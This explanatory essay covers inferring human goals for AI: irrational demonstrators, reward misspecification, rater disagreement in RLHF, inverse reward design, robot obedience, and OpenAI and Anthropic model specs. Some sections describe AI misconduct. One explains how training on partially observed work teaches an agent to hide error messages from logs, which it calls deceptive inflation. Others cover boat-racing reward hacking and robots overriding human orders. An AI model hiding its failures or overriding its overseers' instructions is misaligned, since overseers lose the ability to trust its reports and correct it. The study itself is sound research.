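People don't always share these assumptions. Any Lisp programmer would agree that PRETTYPRNT is a typing error. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions will probably be enough to identify a mistyped hour, but they are less likely to settle whether a manager who keeps postponing a report is procrastinating or has better things to do.

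### Mistakes that reveal the goal

A person's irrationality can help a learner that models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A perfect planner values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what will follow, and each irrationality changes one part of that calculation. In small random problems, the learner was given the kind of irrationality involved. For seven of the eight kinds, at the most informative strength tested, it inferred the reward function better than it could from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses.

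Short-sightedness shows why. In a driving simulation, a car has to merge between two others. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges and stays in the lane, whether they care a lot about speed or only a little. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed leaves the road to overtake the car in front, and otherwise merges. The short-sighted driver's behaviour therefore reveals how much they care about speed. The learner had to choose among four equally probable sets of preferences, so guessing would give the true one 25%. Converting the learner's average log scores back into probabilities gives the following:

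| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true preferences |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

Random mistakes can be informative too. A perfectly rational manager always picks the Tuesday slot, whether it beats Thursday by one point or three. A noisily rational manager with a β of 1 picks Tuesday 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so a learner that sees enough choices can tell how strongly the manager prefers Tuesday. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while a noisily rational person's policy reveals it completely.

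The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. Suppose a person on a grid walks to a small nearby reward because they didn't look far enough ahead to see a bigger one. A learner that expects noisy rationality assumes the person considered both, and concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one. In the simulations, a learner that treated irrational people as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. This wrong assumption did far more damage than any difference between types of irrationality.

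A rough model of a person's irrationality was often good enough. A learner that knew a person was short-sighted, but was wrong about how short-sighted or in what way, still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. However, these simulated people had one irrationality each, and the learner was told about it in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a learner can't identify a real person's irrationality from behaviour alone.

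### Which teacher models tolerate error

Mathematical work on misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's assumptions and the truth, shows which wrong assumptions a learner can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask when a learner with unlimited data will still infer a good enough reward function from a teacher who doesn't behave as it assumes. "Good enough" can mean that the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one, or, more strictly, that it ranks all policies in the same order.

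They compare three teacher models: the optimal model, the noisily rational model, and maximum causal entropy, which describes a teacher who seeks reward but also gives some weight to keeping their choices random.

| The learner's model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the teacher takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | A wrong β |
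| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness, and some others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong weight on randomness |

A learner that expects a perfect teacher treats every action as the best available, so it cannot recognise a mistake. Under the noisily rational model, the learner will still find the best policy even if the teacher's errors follow a pattern quite unlike the exponential rule, as long as the teacher's most frequent choice is the right one.

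Overestimating β makes a learner overconfident, but this does less harm when the learner has seen many choices. Suppose a manager with a β of 1 picks Tuesday 73% of the time because it is one point better. A learner that assumes a β of 3 will eventually infer from the same 73% that Tuesday is only a third of a point better. It gets the strength of the preference wrong but still ranks Tuesday first. After only one choice, however, the same learner is much too sure that the choice wasn't an accident.

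Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that under all three models, even a tiny error about how the teacher discounts future rewards, or about how actions change the world, can ruin the inference. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1. If the learner is wrong about the teacher's discount rate by any amount, nothing can guarantee that the reward function it infers is closer than 0.5 to the teacher's.

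For example, suppose the learner assumes that a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much as a reward now. Its inferred reward function might include 900 extra points for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 points for leaving it on the next step. These extras cancel out, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so they don't affect the behaviour the learner predicts, and no observation can rule them out. But if the right figure is 0.91, the extras add up to 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10, which is enough to make the learner avoid a room that the teacher slightly likes. Larger extras could make the error arbitrarily large.

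Small errors in the observed behaviour can also mislead the learner. A manager who picks Tuesday 50.1% of the time and one who picks it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, but the learner infers opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate's distance doesn't account for the strength of preferences, so this counts as a total failure even though neither manager cares much. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a less strict measure might allow weaker guarantees. Limiting the possible reward functions might also remove some of the worst cases, provided the true one is still included. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the subject at greater length and reaches the same result about β.

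These theorems are about what a learner can guarantee in the worst case. They don't contradict the finding that a rough model of short-sightedness usually helps, because a learner can do well on average without such a guarantee.

### Options the teacher never considered

A choice can also mislead a learner that is wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shop that sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull-looking pack with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. As in the choice between Tuesday and Thursday, an undecided robot that assumes a one-point preference and a β of 3 becomes 95% sure that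 the shopper prefers the flashy pack, when the purchase should have left it at 50%.

Freedman and colleagues tested this kind of error with simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. One robot had the correct list of routes the person could have shown, and another had a wrong list. The table gives the average reward lost because of the wrong list. A negative number means the error happened to help.

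| Could the person choose the best route? | The robot's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some routes missing, some wrongly included | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some routes missing, some wrongly included | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, but one loss in the last row reached 24.7. In the worst case, the person can choose only between two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly believes that every alternative was shorter and had less lava, so it concludes that the person wants a long walk through as much lava as possible, which is the opposite of what the person wants.

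Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options rather than too few. This wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's list was already too long, but judging by the table, such errors seem to do relatively little harm. The choice lists in these experiments were mostly random, but real people overlook options less randomly. In one further test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might if they took "goal" to mean "end". This small difference led the robot to infer a badly wrong reward function.

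### Disagreement among people who rate answers

Developers of language models face these problems with many teachers at once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they typically ask several people to compare each pair of answers, then train a reward model on the results. If raters disagree, developers usually take the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which at least three people had judged each pair of answers. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these disputed pairs and looked for the causes of disagreement. The table shows some of the main causes, and a pair could have several.

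| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Matters of taste, such as style in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a kind of database. One model introduced itself as a reliable server, while the other displayed a prompt for typing commands. Both readings are reasonable, so a rater who prefers either one hasn't made a mistake. If the samples are representative, underspecified tasks contribute to rater disagreement on about 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2.

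Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from people's preferences and not from rating errors. Their evidence makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because finding a sensible reason for a choice doesn't prove that the rater had that reason. Asking the same rater twice is a better test. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that:

P(two raters disagree) − P(one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer) = τ / 2

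Here τ measures the lasting differences between raters. Suppose two raters disagree about a pair 40% of the time. If individual raters also contradict themselves 40% of the time, the disagreement is all noise. If they contradict themselves only 10% of the time, lasting differences account for the other 30 percentage points. The test can't distinguish a lasting preference from a lasting mistake, though, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains. A rater who is always fooled by confident nonsense is perfectly consistent.

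Using expert raters doesn't remove the disagreement either. *MultiPref* also includes ratings by screened experts, and according to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two experts who judged each pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, so on about half the pairs an expert "majority" depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that most raters judged similar cases more consistently than chance. Consistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no distinct group of bad raters for a developer to remove. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that the causes of disagreement can interact, since unclear wording may lead people from different backgrounds to interpret it in systematically different ways.

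Ordinary reward models lose most of this information. Zhang and colleagues found that theirs favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual rating. They also trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer. Given two pairs of answers, one that divided raters and one they agreed on, these models could pick out the pair that divided them about 62% of the time on MultiPref and up to 65% on HelpSteer2, while the ordinary models did worse than guessing. Two larger reward models from other developers, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, also did worse than guessing on MultiPref, so the problem wasn't the size of the researchers' own models, which they had trained from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

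### What averaging does to different wishes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns when ratings depend on what they call hidden context, which is information the model doesn't have, such as a rater's income, mood or instructions. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions and asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

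Suppose, for example, that 80% of users have high incomes and gain 1 point from seeing other advice instead. The remaining 20% gain 10 points from learning about the grant. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average, and the other advice is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. But the other advice wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that here means the average probability that raters prefer an answer to the alternatives. This score reflects how many people prefer an answer, but not how strongly. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. If the low-income students gained only 0.1 points from learning about the grant, they would still prefer the advice about it, so the comparisons would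 be the same, but the other advice would now be better on average.

They identify a case in which averaging works. If the hidden influences are random errors that affect every answer in the same way, the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit, as intended. Collecting more ratings can therefore cancel out such errors, but it can't reconcile people who want different things. However, ranking by average benefit gives extra influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences, and the Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport what they prefer.

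Their remedy was an early version of predicting a range of scores. They tested it on a well-known dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They didn't tell the model which standard each rater had used. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. That fell to 13% for a model that predicted a range of scores and judged each answer by the bottom of its range. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The harmful answers had a wide range because they were helpful by one standard and bad by the other.

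### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater can have clear wishes and reason well but still reward the wrong behaviour, because they didn't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log.

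Suppose an agent tries to install some software and fails. The rater values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6, and no attempt at 0. When the log contains no error message, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try. The expected value is 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6, so the rater prefers the clean log to an honest error message. Training on such ratings teaches the agent to hide its errors. If the rater thought a hidden failure was 90% likely, the expected value of a clean log would be −5.4, which is worse than −5, so the agent would get a better rating by showing the error.

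Suspicion causes a different problem. Some installations print no message when they succeed. A rater who tends to assume that silence means the agent did nothing will reward an agent for printing a long report, even if the rater would rather not read it.

Lang and colleagues call these two results deceptive inflation, in which the agent makes raters overestimate its work more, and overjustification, in which it gives up real value so that they underestimate its work less. They consider cases where what raters see is fully determined by what happened, and standard training produces a policy that looks best to raters but isn't the best. They prove that such a policy must show at least one of the two results. The agent can do either without intending to deceive anyone. The theorem also assumes that raters are noisily rational given what they believe, and real raters could easily do worse.

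A learner can do better if it knows what raters saw and what they concluded from it. Lang and colleagues tested such a learner in four small simulations. It found the best policy in three of them, once partly by luck, while the standard method found it in none. But some ambiguity can remain even when the learner's model of the rater is perfect. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, the learner can infer only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is, so it can't tell whether the rater minds the suppression. Without such ambiguity, small errors in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, which is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results about discounting.

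*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach. For the simplest case, in which the system understands the visible record no better than the rater does, the paper proposes training the reward model only on what the rater saw. The reward model then can't attribute the rater's approval to events the rater didn't know about.

Another approach, proposed in *RLHS* (2025), is to ask people to rate outcomes after they have experienced them. People are less uncertain about what has happened than about what will happen, and a system has less room to influence their judgement. This should help when an installation fails, because the user will find out when they try to open the program. It would help less if the agent had deleted a backup without telling anyone and nobody needed it until a year later.

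## Following the words or the inferred goal

A learner that has worked out what its teacher probably wants must still decide what to do when the instruction calls for something else. The manager who mixes up a.m. and p.m. 20% of the time asked for a call with Dana at 6 a.m., but there was about a 71% chance that the manager meant 6 p.m. The agent can book 6 a.m. as instructed, or it can treat the words as evidence of what the manager wants and book 6 p.m.

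If both wrong bookings are equally bad, the agent should choose 6 p.m. But overriding a correct request may be worse than carrying out a mistaken one. A manager who mistyped can find the error in the message and type more carefully next time, but that won't help a manager who correctly asked for 6 a.m. and missed the call. If overriding a correct request is three times as bad, the expected harm is 5/7 × 1 = 0.71 for following the words and 2/7 × 3 = 0.86 for overriding them. The agent should then book 6 a.m., even though the manager probably meant 6 p.m. Asking would often be better than either, but the manager may not be there to answer.

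### A written objective as evidence

Designers who write reward functions also leave things out. Researchers call the written function a proxy reward because it may differ from the one the designer intended. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the proxy as the goal. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should instead treat the proxy as evidence about the goal, and interpret it based on the situations the designer had in mind.

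In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for reaching the target and for avoiding grass where possible. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function gives the robot no good reason to avoid it, and the robot may drive straight in if it later comes across some.

The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a particular proxy to the extent that it leads to behaviour the designer really wants in the training environment, where the designer develops and tests it:

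P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training)

This is the noisily rational choice rule again. The options are the reward functions Alice could have written, and β measures how good she is at designing them. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward:

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward)

The first formula is hard to use because, to turn its scores into probabilities, the robot has to add up the scores of all the proxies Alice could have written, and work out how a robot would behave under each one. The total is different for each candidate true reward, so the robot can't skip this step. If it did, a reward function that gave 1,000 points for any behavior would look extremely probable.

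Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One estimates the total from a random sample of proxies. The other computes how the robot would behave in training under Alice's actual proxy, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had been given β demonstrations of that behaviour. The number β is larger when Alice is assumed to be better at designing rewards.

### What an untested case does to the calculation

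Suppose the short route to the target crosses lava, and taking a detour loses 1 point. Alice's proxy gives lava a value of 0. The robot considers two possibilities, that lava is harmless and that crossing it loses 10 points. Alice could have written a proxy to match either.

If the training environment contained no lava, both proxies would have produced exactly the same behaviour there. Alice was therefore equally likely to write the one she did whatever she thinks of lava, so her proxy reveals nothing about it. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, they still are, and the average costs are:

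Crossing the lava: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 10 = 5

Taking the detour: 1

The robot should take the detour, as it should whenever the chance that the penalty for lava is 10 is above 10%. A robot that takes the proxy literally treats that penalty as 0 and crosses the lava.

Now suppose the training environment did contain this lava crossing. Alice's proxy would have sent the robot across, for a penalty of 10 if she minds lava, and the other proxy would have sent it around, for a penalty of 1. With β = 1, the probability that Alice would have written her proxy is only 1 / (1 + exp(9)), or about 0.0001, if she minds lava, and 0.73 if she thinks lava is harmless. The robot should conclude that the chance of lava carrying a penalty of 10 is about 1 in 6,000, and drive across.

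The same written objective can therefore justify opposite actions, depending on where its author tested it. Instructions in words work similarly. The manager might have told the agent to accept every client invitation at a time when clients sent two a week. That instruction is good evidence about how to handle ordinary invitations, but poor evidence about what to do when a client's faulty calendar system sends 300 overnight.

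### Why the robot plans for the worst

The example above assumed that lava could be harmless or bad but not good, though nothing in Alice's proxy or the training environment rules out good lava. If lava is as likely to add 10 points as to subtract 10, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximises average reward will cross it to avoid losing points on the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average over many reward functions is the same as planning with a single average reward function. The robot's plan would therefore not take into account the uncertainty it had worked out.

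They therefore add risk-averse planning. The robot samples reward functions from its beliefs and looks for the route with the best worst-case result. Crossing the lava could reduce the reward by 10, while the detour reduces it by only 1, so the robot takes the detour.

Rewards have no natural zero, so this kind of planning can produce different decisions depending on an arbitrary choice of where to put it. Suppose option A is 3 points better than option B under one reward function and 1 point worse under another. If we set B's value to 0 in both cases, A's worst case is −1, so the robot picks B. If we set A's value to 0 instead, B's worst case is −3, so the robot picks A.

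The robot needs something to compare its options with, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several baselines. Using the robot's starting position makes it tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Using how the robot would have behaved in training worked best. They suspect this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route.

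### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps they called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. They measured how often a robot entered a lava square.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava as a separate type of terrain. The literal robot acted on whatever value the proxy gave lava. The robot that used inverse reward design inferred that this value had made no difference in training, and avoided the lava.

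Another version gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A literal robot could head for the lava if its proxy relied on the first sensor. But a reward function based on the second sensor would have worked just as well in training, so the robot that used inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognised. This setup imitates a well-known failure in a boat-racing game, where an AI system sailed in circles collecting points because its reward function counted points and not winning.

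In two harder versions, the robot couldn't observe terrain types directly and had only 50 noisy numbers for each square. Alice had forgotten that lava might exist, and wanted to give the target 1 point, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. In one version, a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain converted the raw numbers into a reward. The robot that used inverse reward design still avoided lava, although it had no label for lava. In the other version, a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. Both robots then did worse, partly because the program sometimes classified lava as the target.

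A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They therefore expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important. Their method also needs the true reward function, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, no simple weighting of colours would be likely to capture what Alice wants. The experiment used simulated designers, but real designers may make the same kind of error repeatedly, which the method doesn't allow for.

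### Orders from someone who makes mistakes

An order given on the spot is usually better evidence of what the teacher wants than a reward function written months earlier, because the teacher can see the current situation. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues asked whether a robot should ever disobey such an order.

In each round of their model, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Both receive the same reward, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but only the person knows how it is calculated. Each action has several features, such as its speed or price, and the reward is a weighted sum of these. The robot tries to learn the weights from the orders. The person is noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes.

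Suppose an agent books a weekly meeting and thinks the manager is equally likely to prefer Tuesday or Thursday, by one point in either case. The manager has a β of 0.5 and orders Tuesday for five weeks, then Thursday in the sixth. Each order for a day multiplies the odds that the manager prefers that day by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The Thursday order cancels one Tuesday order, which leaves odds of exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of Tuesday. The agent is now 88% sure that Tuesday is better. If it ignores the latest order and books Tuesday, it expects to gain 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 points.

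Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot, which takes whichever action has the highest reward under its average estimate of the weights, does at least as well on average as a blindly obedient one. This follows because obeying every order is one of the policies available to the robot, so the best available policy must be at least as good. The theorem is only about averages, and in the example the agent still has a 12% chance of overriding a correct order.

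They also prove that the best robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person never makes a mistake, the action they order is best under every set of weights that fits their past orders, so it is also best on average. If the person makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise some mistaken orders, and from then on it does better by disobeying them. A less rational person gains more from this in the long run but has to wait longer, because the robot learns less from their orders.

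### When the robot's model leaves something out

These guarantees assume that the robot's model is correct. Suppose the manager ordered Thursday in the sixth week because of a rail strike on Tuesday. A robot whose model includes only the day of the week cannot represent that reason. It can explain the order only as a mistake, so it books Tuesday and nobody turns up.

Milli and colleagues studied this in simulations with ten possible actions, usually described by ten features. They set their rationality parameter to 2, but they divide by it, so it corresponds to a β of 0.5. Someone with that β chooses the better of two actions 62% of the time when it is better by one point and 88% when it is better by four.

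Robots that lacked some of the features the person cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could earn less reward than a blindly obedient robot. Extra features that the person did not care about were much less harmful. A robot with extra features was more obedient than one with the correct list, but it still did better than a blindly obedient robot and eventually learned to ignore the extra features. Designers should therefore give a robot too many features rather than too few.

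The simulated robots used a simpler estimate than the best possible robot does. They picked the weights that made the person's orders most probable and ignored any prior beliefs. A wrong β doesn't change how such a robot ranks actions, so it acts the same way regardless. A wrong β can change what the best possible robot does, because that robot uses β to decide how far the orders should outweigh its prior.

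The simpler robot also follows the teacher's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice, provided the size of the weights is suitably limited. An order that no such weights would make best is a sign that the model is missing something. Suppose three hotels score −1, 0 and 1 for location, and the same for comfort. The third hotel is best if the manager's weights for location and comfort add up to more than zero, and the first is best if they add up to less than zero, so the middle hotel can never be the single best choice. An agent that knows only about location and comfort can't make sense of an order to book the middle hotel, but the order could make sense if the manager also cares about price.

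Milli and colleagues turned this into a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own estimates. It then checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed that order if it had been the first it received. If the robot's model has the right features, nearly all the orders should pass this check. If too few pass, the robot treats its model as missing a feature and keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimates. With ten orders and a pass mark of 95%, a single order that failed the check would keep the robot obeying.

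In the simulations, robots that used this test outperformed the others when features were missing and matched them when none were. But the test can detect a missing feature only if the feature affects the first ten orders. If there is no rail strike in the first ten weeks, the agent may pass the test and still override the manager in the eleventh.

In the long term, Milli and colleagues want robots to decide intelligently when to obey. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in snow, they write, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. Until the models are good enough, they want robots to err on the side of obedience.

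### What developers ask of language models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says a model should consider "not just the literal wording of instructions, but also the underlying intent". The model should take into account the plausible unstated goals of users, developers, third parties and OpenAI itself. If an instruction is ambiguous, it should generally assume that the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want. This in effect specifies the model's prior over what users want.

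That version also limits what a model may do with the goals it infers. It can use them to understand a request, but it must not pursue them in ways that are not "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. A model carrying out a longer task has to stay within the scope it agreed with the user, even if going outside it seems better for the user.

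OpenAI has separate guidance for suspected mistakes. If a user seems to have left out the word "not", the model should lean towards checking with them before doing anything that might be harmful. If a user asks it to delete old promotional e-mails, one recommended response is to offer to archive them instead, because it might delete the wrong ones. This is somewhat like planning for the worst case in Lavaland, since archiving loses little if the user did want the e-mails deleted.

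How much evidence a model needs before overriding a default also depends on the default. A user who asks a model to talk like a realistic pirate doesn't have to add that swearing is fine, because the context is enough to override the guideline against it. But users can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction, so that any departure from them is visible, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains.

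OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the change was made because models are taking more consequential actions and so need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version has five core values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". A new subsection covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), relayed a Reuters report that models are to understand the intentions of users, developers and OpenAI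 instead of simply carrying out instructions literally. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully do what the new version asks.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that in many of the added examples, several principles support the same answer. Such examples do little to show a model what to do in hard cases, where the wording and the apparent intention conflict.

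Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the final authority on how it wants its model Claude to behave, and uses it in training. Anthropic prefers to explain the reasons for the behaviour it wants, so that Claude can apply broad principles to new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically. For a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour, it relies on fixed rules that it calls hard constraints. OpenAI uses more explicit rules, but both companies combine rules with judgement.

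Developers also advertise how closely their models follow instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described GPT-4.1 in May 2025 as "even stronger at precise instruction following" than GPT-4o. A model can be precise without being literal, for example by respecting a word limit while still inferring what the user left out. In March 2026, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 Thinking's ability to show users a plan before it answered, so that they could redirect it while it worked. Such a plan lets users correct a wrong guess about their goal before the model acts on it.

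### The case for following the words

People can plan around a literal assistant. If the same words always have the same effect, a user who gets the wrong result can change the words and expect a different one. When an assistant acts on its own idea of the user's purpose, the result also depends on its conclusions about the user, which the user can't see. OpenAI defends explicit rules and defaults on similar grounds. It says they reduce variation between similar requests and help people tell whether surprising behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice.

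An assistant also knows less about the situation than the person giving the order. OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows a user's full circumstances, what they will do with its answer, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. In this everyday version of the missing-feature problem, an order with a good reason behind it can look like a mistake to an assistant that was never told the reason, and greater intelligence doesn't solve this.

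Intelligence also does not settle disagreements about values. OpenAI accepts that in subjects like mathematics, where there is a right answer, a capable model can often use its own reasoning instead of detailed rules. But if a model's only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no specific rules to argue about or change, and the model would decide all the difficult cases itself.

Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, accepts that the Model Spec works well only if models follow the spirit of their rules, but he worries about where such reasoning could lead in much more capable systems. He refers to Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which robots that must not harm people infer a wider duty to protect humanity and begin to steer its history, though each step looks like a reasonable interpretation of what their makers wanted.

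A simpler policy would make such a change easier to notice. If a system is supposed to do what its instructions say, its developers know something has gone wrong when it stops doing so. When a system is supposed to serve its users' deeper purposes instead, developers may not be able to tell whether a departure from the instructions is good judgment or the first sign of a serious fault.

Manipulative users can also exploit a system that interprets its instructions. A customer might tell a sales assistant that the shop's owner would surely want to sell a loyal customer a car for $1. OpenAI tries to prevent this by forbidding its models to let a user's arguments affect how they interpret rules with more authority than the user.

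### The case for acting on the inferred goal

An assistant has to infer something to carry out almost any request, and often the words leave too much open to be followed on their own, as with the request to move Friday's meeting. The disagreement is about the smaller number of cases where the words settle what to do but the learner thinks the teacher wanted something else.

In some of those cases, following the words would be absurd. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files, which does leave the desktop clean. A literal assistant is predictable only to someone who can foresee every way of satisfying an instruction. Midas, for example, didn't foresee that his wish would turn his food to gold. Most people find it far easier to predict what a sensible colleague would do.

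Rules also tend to fail in situations their writers didn't imagine. Anthropic accepts that rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but warns that a model can apply them badly in unforeseen cases or follow them too rigidly. In Lavaland, for example, Alice chose her reward function to work well in training and didn't think about lava, so the robot that obeyed it exactly drove into the lava.

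This weakens the argument from missing features. An agent with a poor model of its manager should distrust its reasons for overriding an order, but following an order written for other circumstances may also be risky. The two results are compatible if we consider whether the person has seen the current situation. In Milli and colleagues' setup, the person gives a new order every round, knowing which actions are available, whereas Alice wrote her reward function before anyone had encountered lava. A learner has more reason to trust a teacher's words when the teacher is looking at the same problem than when the teacher wrote them long before it arose.

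How a learner acts on its uncertainty also matters. Because the robot in Lavaland is uncertain, it takes a slightly longer route that is acceptable under every reward function it is considering. The agent that books Tuesday against the manager's order acts only on its best guess. An unnecessary detour wastes a little time, but wrongly overriding the order defeats the manager's purpose. Inference is therefore easier to defend when it makes a learner more careful than when it leads the learner to substitute a different action. But too much caution is also a problem, since an agent that postponed every unfamiliar task would be of little use.

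### How courts read rules

Lawyers have long argued about a similar choice. A textual reading applies the ordinary meaning of a law's words, while a purposive reading interprets them in light of what the law was meant to achieve. In a famous example, a rule bans vehicles from a park, and some veterans want to put a working army truck there on a pedestal as a war memorial. A strictly textual reading keeps the truck out because it is a vehicle. A purposive reading probably allows it, because a truck on a pedestal doesn't endanger anyone or disturb the peace.

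Textualists have two main replies. People need to be able to learn what the law requires by reading it, without guessing how a judge will interpret its purpose. And the many legislators who voted for a law may have had different purposes, so there may be no single intention to find.

Both replies are much weaker for a private request. The manager's message about Friday's meeting has one author, and nobody else has made plans that depend on its exact wording. If the agent understands the manager's purpose, it has little reason to follow the literal wording instead. A developer's published rules are more like a law. Many people help write them, companies build products around them, and users with opposing views are subject to the same rules.

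OpenAI itself compares the Model Spec to law. A written constitution can't anticipate every case, so a legal system also needs rulings that settle unclear ones. OpenAI wants the Model Spec to do both jobs, and the document includes short examples of good and bad responses near the boundary between them. OpenAI also values published rules because anyone who wants to change them has to do so openly. An assistant that gradually reinterpreted a rule to suit its purpose could change the rule without anyone deciding to. Anthropic doesn't intend its constitution to be a rigid legal document, and adds that legal constitutions aren't necessarily rigid either.

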